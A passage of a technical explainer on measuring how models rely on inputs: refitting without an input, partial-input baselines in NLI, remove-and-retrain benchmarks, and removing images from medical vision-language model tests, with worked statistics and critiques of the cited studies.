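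The same problem can occur in a table. Suppose a lending model computes a score of 5 − 4 × m, where m is 1 if the applicant has ever missed a payment and 0 otherwise. For an applicant with a clean record, m is already 0, so setting it to 0 leaves the score at 5. Setting it to 1 lowers the score to 1, which shows how much the applicant benefits from the clean record. Replacing m with values from other applicants would also reveal this reliance, because some of them have missed payments. If a quarter of them have, the average score after replacement is 4. A black or grey patch on a photograph cannot reveal that a model relies on an object's absence, because the patch never contains the missing object.

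In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) define this kind of reliance for any unit in a network, including its outputs. A unit encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the input lowers the unit's activation, the number it computes. They trained a tiny network to tell images with a green pixel from images without one. Both kinds also contained 8 to 12 pixels of other colours. The output for "no green pixel" learned a positive weight for the other colours and a negative weight for green.

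With made-up weights, such an output might be 0.1 for each non-green pixel minus 3 for each green one. An image of ten pixels, none of them green, would score 1. Removing one pixel would lower the score to 0.9, and a tester who only removed pixels would conclude that the network detects red and blue. Adding a green pixel to the original image would lower the score to −2.

Anything could be absent from an image, so there is no obvious list of things to insert. Hesse and colleagues searched ImageNet for the patches that gave each unit its lowest activation. They then took the 100 images that activated the unit most and pasted one of these patches, 48 by 48 pixels, into a random corner of each. For comparison, they also pasted in random patches, which show how much of the drop comes from the pasting itself. The figures are averages over the units in the last layer before the classification:

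| Network | No patch | Random patch | Least activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 (convolutional) | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 |
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| ViT-B/16 (vision transformer) | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 |

The effect is large in the two convolutional networks and smaller in the transformer. In several examples, the patches that most suppressed a unit responding to one dog breed showed a similar breed, as with Border Collies and Leonbergers. This makes sense for a classifier that has to separate similar breeds, but Hesse and colleagues describe the pattern only qualitatively and do not count how often it occurs.

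Their last experiment shows why absence matters when somebody tries to repair a model. In one collection of skin photographs, colourful patches often appear next to benign lesions. Hesse and colleagues exaggerated this by putting a patch in every benign training image and in no malignant one. They then trained a network with a standard penalty that discourages it from using the patch as evidence for "benign", and another with an added penalty for using the patch as evidence against "malignant":

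| Test images | Accuracy, standard penalty | Accuracy, both penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, with patch | 96% | 91% |
| Benign, without patch | 66% | 74% |
| Malignant, without patch | 88% | 88% |
| Malignant, with patch | 17% | 43% |

Removing the patch from the benign images lowers the first network's accuracy by 30 percentage points, which gives some warning of a problem. The malignant images contain no patch to remove, and the network appears to work well on them. Inserting a patch into these images lowers accuracy by 71 points, because the network treats the absence of a patch as a sign of cancer.

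Hesse and colleagues conclude that using both penalties largely removes the bias, because accuracy on images without patches then matches the 81% of a network trained on unbiased data. That comparison omits the insertion test, in which the second network still loses 45 points. Some of this loss may occur because no malignant training image had a patch, making the combination unfamiliar. Inserting patches into malignant images and testing the network trained on unbiased data would show how much of the loss remains without the bias, but Hesse and colleagues do not report this result.

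## Removing an input and training again

Refitting compares the held-out errors of two models, one trained with the input and one without it. This avoids replacement values, which can mislead because the network was never trained to treat them as missing. As in the earlier example, where the error rose by 0.19, the difference in error measures the information the other inputs don't provide.

### A confidence interval for one omitted input

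Lei, G'Sell and colleagues (2016), in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression*, turned this comparison into a statistical test called leave-one-covariate-out inference, or LOCO. ("Covariate" is a statistician's word for an input.) It has five steps:

1. Split the data at random into two halves.
2. Train a model on the first half with all the inputs.
3. Repeat the whole training procedure on the same half without the input, including any tuning.
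4. For each example in the second half, subtract the full model's absolute error from the reduced model's.
5. Average these differences. The standard error is their standard deviation divided by the square root of their number, and the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the average.

Suppose a shop refits its electricity model without temperature and tests both models on ten days. The reduced model's error minus the full model's is −1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3 and 38 kilowatt-hours. The average difference is 5 and its standard error is 3.7, so the confidence interval runs from −2.2 to 12.2. The interval includes zero even though the reduced model did worse on nine of the ten days, because one extreme day inflates the standard error.

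Lei and colleagues suggest that the median, here 1.5, may be more stable. The sign test checks whether the median is above zero by counting positive differences. If the true median were zero, the probability of nine or more positive differences out of ten would be 11/1,024, or about 0.01. This test works for small samples, whereas the interval for the average is only approximate.

Lei and colleagues demonstrated the method on simulated data with 200 examples and 500 inputs, of which only five affected the target. A lasso trained on half the examples selected 17 inputs, including all five relevant ones. They then refitted the lasso without each of the 17 in turn and computed intervals for the median rise in error, corrected for the number of tests. The intervals for the five relevant inputs were well above zero, and those for the other 12 were close to zero.

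These intervals apply to the particular models trained on the first half. A trained network also depends on its random starting weights, so a small gap between one full network and one reduced network may be due to chance. Training several of each from different starting weights shows how large these chance gaps are.

A tester can also shuffle the input, rather than delete it, before retraining. Hooker and Mentch prefer this for statistical comparisons because both models then have the same number of inputs. In their ten-input simulation, shuffling and deleting ranked the inputs in the same order, apart from random variation.

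### Importance to the best possible model

Because a poor or rigid model can distort the result of refitting, Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2020), in *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance*, define importance without reference to any particular model:

importance of s = V(f₀) − V(f₀,₋ₛ)

Here s is an input or a group of inputs, f₀ is the best possible prediction function, f₀,₋ₛ is the best one that doesn't use s, and V measures how well a function predicts, for example by R² or accuracy. The result can't be negative, because the functions considered for f₀ include those that don't use s.

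The best functions are unknown, so the tester estimates them with flexible machine learning. To use all the data, the tester splits it into, say, five parts, trains a full and a reduced model on four, and measures the difference in their performance on the fifth. The tester repeats this with each part as the test set and averages the five differences.

Suppose that the full models classify 850 of 1,000 examples correctly and the reduced models 800. The full models alone are right on 80 examples, and the reduced models alone on 30. The estimated importance is the average difference per example, 0.05. Each example contributes 1, −1 or 0 to this average, and the variance of these values is 0.11 − 0.05² = 0.1075. The standard error is therefore √(0.1075/1,000) = 0.010, and the approximate 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.07.

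This calculation treats the trained models as if they were the best possible ones. Williamson and colleagues show that this can be justified in large samples because performance is flat near its maximum. If a model's predictions typically differ from the best ones by 0.1, its average squared error is only 0.01 higher. This requires the models to approach the best ones quickly enough as the data grow, which nobody can guarantee for a large network trained on a few hundred patients.

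The interval fails when the true importance is zero. The best function with the input is then the same as the best one without it, so the sampling errors in their measured performance cancel out. Only the small error from imperfect training remains, and the formula treats that error as negligible. The standard error also shrinks towards zero, and the interval contains the true value less often than it should.

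Williamson and colleagues restore the sampling error by evaluating the full and reduced models on different examples. If the accuracies of 0.85 and 0.80 came from 500 examples each, the standard error would be √(0.85 × 0.15/500 + 0.80 × 0.20/500) = 0.024, and the interval would run from 0.003 to 0.097, more than twice as wide as before. This is a large loss of precision, but a test of whether the importance is zero isn't valid unless the two models are evaluated on separate examples.

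With enough data, such a test will also flag inputs of trivial importance. The tester can instead ask whether the importance exceeds a minimum, such as 0.01. In the example, the estimate is (0.05 − 0.01)/0.024 = 1.67 standard errors above that minimum, just above the 1.645 required for a one-sided test at the 5% level.

Researchers continue to build on both methods. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) describes the LOCO quantity as a generalisation of R² from regression, up to scaling. *Variable Importance Identification Through Lazy Training for Binary Classification* (2026) combines Williamson and colleagues' definition of importance with lazy training, in which a network's weights stay close to their starting values.

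### When the new model finds a substitute

Suppose a network detects pneumonia partly from a hospital's stamp in the corner of the X-ray, because that hospital treats the sickest patients. The hospital's scanner also produces slightly darker images. A network trained without the stamp could learn to use the darkness instead and reach the same accuracy. Retraining would correctly show that the stamp adds no unique information, but the original network would still fail if the hospital changed its stamp.

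A small rise in error after retraining without an input is not evidence that the original network ignored that input. To test whether it did, the tester has to change the input and run the original network.

### Can the dataset be solved without the question?

Refitting can also test a dataset. A partial-input baseline is a model trained on only part of the input, usually a part that shouldn't be enough to determine the answer. If it beats chance by a wide margin, the dataset contains clues that its makers didn't intend.

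The best-known case is natural language inference, where a model takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction), or leaves it open (neutral). To build SNLI, a dataset of 570,000 pairs, researchers showed crowd workers a photo caption as the premise and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind. Each caption therefore has one hypothesis per label, so guessing should be right about a third of the time.

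In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It classified 67.0% of SNLI's test examples correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, a similar dataset with more varied texts, it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with 35.4% and 35.2%.

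The clues came from the workers' shortcuts. To contradict a caption, many added a word such as "nobody" or described somebody as sleeping. "Cat" was another sign of contradiction, probably because many of the photographs showed dogs. Neutral hypotheses tended to be longer and often added a purpose. The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits. Their sample entailment replaced two dogs in a field with "animals outdoors", and both words became signs of entailment.

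In the same year, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, tested ten datasets with a neural network. It beat the most common label on six of them. These are some of its accuracies, with the best published results for models that read both sentences:

| Dataset | Most common label | Hypothesis only | Both sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
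| SNLI | 34.3% | 69.0% | 89.3% |
| MultiNLI (first development set) | 35.5% | 55.5% | 80.6% |
| SPR (sentences from templates) | 65.4% | 86.6% | 80.6% |
| SciTail (school science) | 60.0% | 66.6% | 77.3% |
| SICK (edited captions) | 56.9% | 56.9% | 84.6% |

On SPR, the network trained and tested without the premise scored higher than every published model that used it. A high score on that dataset is therefore no evidence that a model can compare two sentences.

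Gururangan and colleagues went further and concluded that existing models relied heavily on the clues. They divided the SNLI test set into easy examples, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. This gap suggests that the models used the clues, but the easy examples might also be easier for a model that compares the sentences properly. A full model need not use an available clue, just as the pneumonia network need not have used the stamp.

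Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether a model given both the premise and the hypothesis uses the premise. They trained RoBERTa, a pre-trained language model, on SNLI and got 91% accuracy with both sentences and 70% with only one. They then chose examples that a simpler model had solved and rewrote the premise to change the correct label, leaving the hypothesis as it was. A model that relied only on the hypothesis would keep its old answer. In one example, the original premise has a girl walking an ox through a green field, which contradicts the hypothesis that she is riding it in a desert. In the new premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara.

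On the 300 edited SNLI examples, the full model averaged 73% accuracy, so it clearly used the premise. Srikanth and Rudinger describe its accuracy as consistently above 70%, but it was only 42% when the label changed from neutral to entailment. The model may still have relied mainly on the clues in those examples. Srikanth and Rudinger call partial-input baselines "agnostic warning signs", which is fair because a high score shows that a full model could ignore the premise but not that it does. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended the comparison to more tasks and datasets, and found that some full models do rely on such clues, depending on the task and the data.

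A low score doesn't show that a dataset is free of shortcuts either. If workers repeated the premise's last word only when writing entailments, a model could identify those entailments by comparing the two sentences' last words, but not from either sentence alone. The baseline is still worth running because it takes little compute. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) uses one built on ELECTRA, another pre-trained language model. The method also works for other paired inputs, such as chest X-rays and questions about them, where a text-only model can be the baseline.

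### Grading attributions by removal

Removing inputs can also show whether an attribution method has ranked them correctly. For a deletion curve, the tester removes the inputs with the highest scores first and records the model's output after each step. A faster drop in output indicates a better ranking. Suppose a model's output of 10 is the sum of 5, 3, 2 and 0 from four regions of an image. Removing the regions in that order gives outputs of 5, 2, 0 and 0, while the reverse order gives 10, 8, 5 and 0.

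The opposite test, sufficiency, keeps only the top-ranked inputs and measures how much of the original output remains. Keeping the two highest-ranked regions leaves an output of 8, while keeping the two lowest-ranked leaves 2.

Both tests feed the model partly blank inputs, so missingness bias can distort them. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Sara Hooker, Erhan and colleagues proposed retraining as the solution. (She is not the Hooker of Hooker and Mentch.) Their benchmark, remove and retrain, or ROAR, has four steps:

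1. Train a network and compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. In every image, replace the top-ranked 10% of pixels with the mean colour. Make further copies of the dataset with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% replaced.
3. Train new networks from scratch on each modified training set, and measure their accuracy on the matching test set.
4. Compare the drop in accuracy with the drop for pixels chosen at random.

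"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" trained five ResNet-50 networks for each setting on three photograph datasets. On ImageNet, accuracy was 76.68% with intact images. When a random 90% of the pixels were replaced, the original network's accuracy fell to 0.5%, but networks retrained on such images reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels still contained most of the useful information, so the original network's drop in accuracy is weak evidence of which pixels mattered.

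Three common attribution methods (gradients, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients) did no better than a random ranking. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps from 15 noisy copies of an image, did worse than a single map. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random. One squares the maps before averaging them, and the other takes their variance.

### Objections to remove and retrain

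ROAR tests an attribution on a series of newly trained networks, never on the one that the attribution explains. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that ROAR therefore reveals more about which features matter in the dataset, whereas a deletion curve tests one particular network. Sara Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too.

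The argument is weaker when accuracy doesn't drop. If a network uses only one of two identical columns, a correct attribution gives that column all the credit. When that column is removed, the retrained network uses the other copy, so the correct attribution scores poorly on ROAR. Sara Hooker and colleagues suggest removing inputs in stages and looking for a sudden drop in accuracy once every copy is gone. But a correct attribution ranks the unused copy last, alongside the noise, so the drop would come too late to help.

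Photographs contain a lot of such redundancy. In tests on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that for three attribution methods, accuracy didn't fall until 70% of the pixels had been removed.

The amount of computation required is another obstacle. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five levels of removal with three runs each, for a total of 120 trained networks. Its researchers considered this impossible on ImageNet and used CIFAR-10 instead. Sridhar and colleagues add that outsiders can't retrain a model if its owner offers access only over the internet.

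The shape of the removed region can also reveal the label. If an attribution marks exactly the pixels of a dog, removing them leaves a dog-shaped hole, and a retrained network can learn to recognise dogs from the hole. Accuracy then stays high, so a good attribution scores poorly. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) found in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* that this leakage strongly affects the results. They propose remove and debias (ROAD), which fills each missing pixel from its neighbours and adds a little noise to make the hole hard to see. ROAD requires no retraining and reduces the computation by up to 99%. They also report that, with ROAD, different ways of running the test agree better about which attribution methods are best.

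ROAD hasn't settled the matter. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, a paper presented at a workshop in 2026, argue that both benchmarks favour blurry maps. They removed either scattered random pixels or one random rectangle from photographs of birds and retrained the network each time:

| Share of image removed | Accuracy, scattered pixels | Accuracy, one rectangle |
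|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

A rectangle of pixels and a set of scattered pixels can both be chosen without using the network, yet the rectangle would score far better as an explanation under ROAR. Removing a rectangle can hide the whole bird, while removing scattered pixels leaves enough of the image around the gaps to make out what is missing.

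Song and colleagues blurred real attribution maps and ran ROAR and ROAD again. Blurring improved the grade in 76 of 81 comparisons under ROAR and 78 of 81 under ROAD, although some of the differences were small. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the network. They also prove that a map can get a better grade after losing all information about the network. Suppose that an image has two pixels and the label equals the first. The maps for some networks mark the first pixel and the maps for others mark the second, so removing the marked pixel only sometimes removes the information about the label. If the map is replaced with one that marks the first pixel for every network, removing the marked pixel always removes that information, and the grade improves.

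The blurring result is weaker evidence than the random rectangles. Blurring adds no information to a map, but it might still improve the ranking by averaging out noise between neighbouring pixels, just as reversing the worst ranking can produce the best one. The rectangle result can't be explained this way, because a random rectangle contains no information about which pixels matter.

A smooth attribution map can too easily beat a random ranking of single pixels. A fairer control is to give each image the attribution map of a different, randomly chosen image. This preserves the typical size and smoothness of the marked regions but breaks their connection to the image. If an attribution method does no better with the correct maps than with the mismatched ones, the test shows only that the method removes pixels in effective shapes.

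## Taking the image away from medical vision-language models

A vision-language model is a language model that also accepts images. Developers often cite these models' scores on medical exam questions that come with a scan, a photograph or a chart. Testers find out how much of a score depends on the images by asking the same questions without them.

### One test from design to verdict

In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft Research (2025) tested GPT-5 on 743 questions from the image quiz of the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM). It answered 80.9% correctly with the images and 67.6% without them. On 1,141 questions from the journal JAMA, removing the images lowered its accuracy only from 86.6% to 82.9%.

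Many of these questions describe the patient in detail, so a good doctor might also answer them without the image. Gu and colleagues therefore selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer from the text alone. A typical one is "What is the diagnosis?" with five options, such as carcinoid syndrome, dermatomyositis, endocarditis, lichen planus and porphyria. Without the image, a model should do no better than the 20% expected from guessing.

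| Model | With image | Without image | Raw retention | Chance-corrected retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.3% | 37.7% | 57% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.4% | 37.1% | 55% | 36% |
| o3 | 61.7% | 37.7% | 61% | 42% |
| o4-mini | 58.9% | 33.7% | 57% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 46.3% | 3.4% | 7% | −63% |

Raw retention is the accuracy without the image divided by the accuracy with it. It makes models look less dependent on images than they are, because a model that guessed every answer would still retain 20/66.3, or 30%, of GPT-5's score. The correction subtracts the accuracy expected from guessing, c, from both scores:

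chance-corrected retention = (accuracy without image − c) / (accuracy with image − c)

For GPT-5 this is (37.7 − 20) / (66.3 − 20) = 38%. A model that guesses at random without the image scores 0%, and one that loses no accuracy scores 100%.

The formula applies only if a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. GPT-4o often refused to answer, replying that it could not see an image and asking for a description. Each refusal counted as a wrong answer. A model that refused 83% of the questions and guessed the rest would score 3.4%. The figure is therefore almost no evidence of what GPT-4o could infer from the text, and the negative retention suggests that the formula doesn't apply. Refusals may also explain why GPT-4o had the largest drop on the full NEJM set, from 66.9% to 37.3%.

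Small differences in accuracy on 175 questions also call for caution. When Gu and colleagues reordered the answer options without the image, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 37.7% to 32.0%, a drop of only 10 correct answers, from 66 to 56. They took this as a sign that the model relied on the position of the options. Yet with the images present, the same reordering gave GPT-5 8 more correct answers, and Gu and colleagues accepted that this rise might be random.

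A net loss of 10 questions is more convincing when fewer answers changed. If GPT-5 lost 10 correct answers and gained none, a sign test gives a p-value of 0.002. If it lost 30 and gained 20, the p-value is 0.2. Readers can't tell these cases apart if a report gives only the two accuracies.

The main result is much larger than this. GPT-5 answered 116 questions correctly with the images and 66 without them, so it clearly used the images. Its accuracy without them was still clearly above chance, with a 95% confidence interval of about 31% to 45%, so it must have got some information from the text, the options or its memory of the public quiz.

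Gu and colleagues narrowed this down by replacing wrong options with options from other questions. As they replaced more, GPT-5's accuracy without images fell, reaching exactly 20% when all four were new. The model had therefore used the original set of options as a clue. It might have recognised the set from the published quiz or noticed that one diagnosis stood out, and the replacement removed both clues. With images, the same change raised its accuracy to 90.9%, because the new options were easy to rule out.

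In another variant, Gu and colleagues replaced one wrong option with the word "Unknown". GPT-5's accuracy without images rose from 37.7% to 42.9%, which they interpreted as evidence that the model works by elimination. However, a model that guesses at random but never chooses "Unknown" would improve by about as much, from 20% to 25%, because it has only four options left.

### The prompt is part of the removal

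The prompt in these tests still referred to "the provided image" after the image was removed, and instructed the model to reply only with an option. GPT-5 might have scored differently if it had been told that the image was missing.

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, asked models 200 questions about images, such as what type of fracture an X-ray shows, without attaching any image or mentioning that it was missing. On average, the models confidently described details of the nonexistent images more than 60% of the time. Gemini-3-Pro, for example, read out a Texas licence plate. When the prompt included a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models described nonexistent details 90% to 100% of the time. The same could happen in a hospital if a scan failed to upload.

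They then compared two ways of removing the images from three benchmarks. In one, they gave GPT-5.1 the usual prompt without the images. In the other, they also told the model that the image had been removed and that it should take its best guess and write down its reason. Accuracy was lower on all three benchmarks when they told the model to guess. On MMMU-Pro, a set of academic questions, it was lower in 23 of 30 subjects, higher in 5 and equal in 2.

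Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model works in two modes, and that it picks up hidden patterns in the questions only when it behaves as if an image were present. They acknowledge that this is an inference. The added text also included a request for a written reason, which could have affected the answers. Adding only that request to the usual prompt would show how much of the drop it explains.

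Without images, Gemini-3-Pro also scored higher when the prompt named the benchmark, as all of Asadi and colleagues' standard prompts did. A benchmark's name contains no medical information, so the gain suggests that the model had learned something about that benchmark in training, such as its typical answers or some of its questions.

A tester should therefore report the exact wording of the prompt and, if possible, try two prompts. The unchanged prompt shows what would happen if an image went missing unnoticed. Telling the model that the image has been removed is a fairer test of what it can work out from the text, though the model may refuse more often.

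Refusals then have to be scored somehow. Xun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JMed48k*, removed the images from 2,579 questions in Japanese licensing exams for 11 health professions. GPT-5 refused to answer 11.2% of the questions without the image, and the smaller GPT-5 mini refused 20.3%. When Xun and colleagues asked again and allowed guessing, the models got about 25% of the refused questions right, close to the 20% expected by chance. The refusals were therefore mostly justified. The drop in accuracy depends on how they count:

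| Treatment of refusals | Drop for GPT-5 | Drop for GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as wrong | 22.9 points | 23.1 points |
| Given the accuracy of forced guesses | 20.1 points | 18.1 points |
| Left out, along with the same questions with images | 17.0 points | 12.2 points |

Counting refusals as wrong makes the two models look equally dependent on images. Excluding refusals drops the questions on which the model most needed the image. The middle row is the best measure of reliance because it includes every question and compares the models on equal terms.

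### How much accuracy survives

Asadi and colleagues also tested four models on six benchmarks with the usual prompts and no images. The models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average, and the averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%.

These are raw figures. One benchmark, VQA-RAD, consists of 430 yes-or-no questions about radiology images. A model that scored 70% with the images and tossed a coin without them would retain 71%. Asadi and colleagues published enough counts to correct the results for three models on MedXpertQA-MM, a set of 2,000 medical questions with five options each:

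| Model | With images | Without images | Raw retention | Chance-corrected retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% | 64% |
| GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |

Asadi and colleagues state that in every case they tested, accuracy without images exceeded the gain from adding them. These counts contradict the claim for Gemini-3-Pro, which scored 37.9% without images and gained 39.9 points with them. It was the most accurate of the three models with images and the least accurate without them, although more frequent refusals could also have lowered its score without images.

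Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters on ReXVQA, a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. They used 100,000 of the public training questions, with the answers but without the images. On the held-out test questions, the model outperformed every leading vision-language model they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

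The text-only model is a partial-input baseline, so its score shows that ReXVQA's questions and options contain strong clues to the answers, but not that the other models used those clues. The text-only model was also trained on 100,000 questions written in the same way, an advantage the radiologists presumably did not have.

Asadi and colleagues propose repairing such benchmarks by deleting every question that at least one of the compared models answers correctly without the image. This left 23% to 26% of the questions in three benchmarks. GPT-5.1's accuracy with images on MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, fell from 61.5% on the full set to 15.4% on the remaining questions.

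Part of this fall comes from how the questions were selected. If three models guess independently among five options, at least one of them is right on 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of the questions, so the method deletes many questions that need the image. It also keeps questions where the text led every model to a wrong answer, which may be why GPT-5.1 scored below the 20% expected by chance even with the images. Asadi and colleagues recommend the cleaned sets only for comparing the models that took part in the cleaning, and even those comparisons favour models that the text did not mislead.

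### Absent, blank or scrambled images

A tester can leave the image out of the message, replace it with a blank, or scramble it. Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, did all three with the same 400 questions from four medical benchmarks. The blank was a uniform grey. To scramble an image, they cut it into patches of 32 by 32 pixels and rearranged them, which destroys the overall layout but preserves small details. They tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an openly available model, and three versions of it with further training:

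| Model | Real image | Blank | Scrambled | No image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.5% | 43.5% | 43.8% | 34.5% |
| Trained on medical text | 56.3% | 44.8% | 45.8% | 47.0% |
| Trained on medical images and text | 58.8% | 46.3% | 48.8% | 54.8% |
| CORAL | 63.3% | 51.0% | 46.8% | 50.8% |

CORAL is Zafar and colleagues' own model, which they rewarded during training for changing its answer when a similar image replaced the original.

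Leaving out the image lowered the original model's score by 22 points but lowered the score of the version trained on medical images by only 4. Zafar and colleagues conclude from this that the extra training almost eliminated the model's reliance on images. With a blank image, however, the two models' scores fell by nearly the same amount, 13 and 12.5 points respectively.

Replacing the image with a grey rectangle can cause missingness bias, such as a bias towards "no" when the question is whether a tumour is visible. Leaving the image out avoids this but can cause refusals or answers in the wrong format. The original model's score of 34.5% looks suspiciously low for benchmarks with many yes-or-no questions, on which guessing gets half right. If the model often failed to give a usable answer, its drop of 22 points overstates its reliance on images, and the further training may mainly have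 taught it to answer without one. Counting the unusable answers would show how often this happened.

### Gains and losses that cancel

All these comparisons use total accuracy, which can stay the same while many individual answers change. Xun and colleagues therefore recorded whether each model answered each question correctly with the image and without it. This gives four possible outcomes, shown here as percentages of the 2,579 questions, with refusals counted as wrong:

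| Model | Right both times | Right only with image | Right only without | Wrong both times | Net effect of image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 53.2 | 26.6 | 3.7 | 16.6 | +22.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 47.2 | 12.2 | 7.5 | 33.1 | +4.7 |
| Lingshu 32B (medical) | 31.7 | 13.8 | 6.3 | 48.2 | +7.5 |
| Hulu-Med 4B (medical) | 14.8 | 8.3 | 8.0 | 68.9 | +0.3 |
| Hulu-Med 14B (medical) | 24.7 | 8.7 | 9.7 | 56.8 | −1.0 |

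Including an image can turn a model's correct answer into a wrong one. One question describes a 25-day-old girl who vomits after feeding but is gaining weight normally. Without the X-ray, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly recommended laying her on her right side. With the X-ray, it misread the image as showing a twisted bowel and recommended emergency surgery.

For Hulu-Med 4B, the net effect is only 0.3 points, or about 8 questions, but about 420 of its answers changed between right and wrong. The images might have helped and harmed it almost equally often, or the model might have ignored them and its answers varied for other reasons. For example, a model that guessed at random among five options each time would be right only with the image on 16% of the questions and right only without it on another 16%.

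To decide between these explanations, Xun and colleagues used 185 questions whose answer options are themselves images, so a model has to use the images to score above the 20.4% expected by chance. Commercial models averaged 58.6%, open general-purpose models 43.8%, and the eight specialised medical models 19.8%. Xun and colleagues conclude that the medical models weren't using the images.

This is convincing for the five medical models that scored 20% or less. The other three averaged about 25%, so the conclusion is less certain for them. Failing such questions also doesn't prove that a model ignores images in general. GPT-5 scored 5.8% on 52 questions with chemical structures as options, and no model exceeded 10%, although images clearly helped GPT-5 elsewhere.

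The four outcomes also provide a check on other researchers' figures. Zafar and colleagues report the share of questions that each model got right with the image and wrong without it. For all four models, this share equals the net drop in accuracy, which would mean that no model ever got a question right only without its image. That is hard to believe, because the original model got 14% of the questions right with a scrambled image and wrong with the real one. Zafar and colleagues may have calculated the net drop twice under different names.

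### Another patient's image

Replacing an image with one from another patient keeps the input realistic, but the score depends on which answer the tester counts as correct. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and the tester then replaces each image with one that makes a different option correct. A model that ignores images will repeat its answers, so it will still score 80% against the original correct answers but at most 20% against the new ones. A model that reads the new images as accurately as the originals will score 80% against the new correct answers.

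Gu and colleagues made such replacements for 40 NEJM questions. In their examples, the correct answer is the one the new image shows. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and they concluded that models rely on memorised links between images and answers and fail to revise their predictions.

The results suggest instead that GPT-5 often used the new images. If it had ignored them, it would have repeated its original answers. Of those answers, 83.3% were correct for the old images, so at most 16.7% could be correct for the new ones. GPT-5 scored 51.7%, so it changed its answer to match the new image in at least 35% of cases. GPT-4o's accuracy rose slightly, from 36.7% to 41.7%.

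GPT-5 still did worse on the new images, but they may have been harder. Gu and colleagues found them with an image search and checked them by hand, and they acknowledge that the images vary in how clearly they show the disease. In one example, all five models answered "Chiari I malformation" for the original image and "Paget disease" for a new image meant to show a cerebral aneurysm. The second answer was wrong, but the change shows that the models were responding to the new image. GPT-5 may also have seen the original images during training, which would have raised its score on them.

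Zafar and colleagues compared the models' answers after an image swap with the correct answer for the original image, so a small drop in score is a sign of a problem in their test. When they swapped in a similar image, scores fell by at most 6.5 points on medical benchmarks, but by 48 to 61 points on general ones, which include questions about charts and everyday photographs.

However, the new image doesn't always change the correct answer. The method, as described, substitutes the most similar image whose label differs from the original answer, but that label may belong to a different question. Suppose the question is whether a chest X-ray shows an enlarged heart, and the answer is no. The substitute could be another X-ray labelled "yes" because it shows a broken rib. "No" might still be correct, and a model that read both images perfectly would lose no accuracy. Replacing one chart with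 another is much more likely to change the answer. Some of the contrast between medical and general benchmarks may therefore come from the images chosen.

A tester who swaps images should have a clinician confirm the correct answer for each new image, then report how often the model gives the old answer, the new answer, or neither.

### Why a drop may be small

Accuracy may barely fall without the images because the text contains the answer, because the model memorised the questions, or because it ignores images. Each explanation has different consequences. The first calls for a better benchmark, the second for unpublished questions, and the third for a better model. These tests would distinguish them:

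| Test | Text contains the answer | Model memorised the answers | Model ignores images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians answer the questions without the images | Well above chance | Near chance | Could be either |
| Model answers new questions of the same kind, with and without images | Small drop | Large drop | Small drop |
| Model answers new questions that clinicians cannot answer from the text, with and without images | Large drop | Large drop | No drop |

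The first two columns apply only if the model can read medical images when a question requires it. More than one explanation can also be true of the same benchmark.

Existing results support the first explanation in some cases. In Xun and colleagues' study, removing the images lowered the commercial models' scores by an average of 5.7 points on the physicians' exam and 39.8 points on the public health nurses' exam. The same models took both exams, so they can't have been ignoring images in general. Without images, they answered 81.8% of the physicians' questions correctly but only 32.4% of the nurses', so images could add much less on the physicians' exam.

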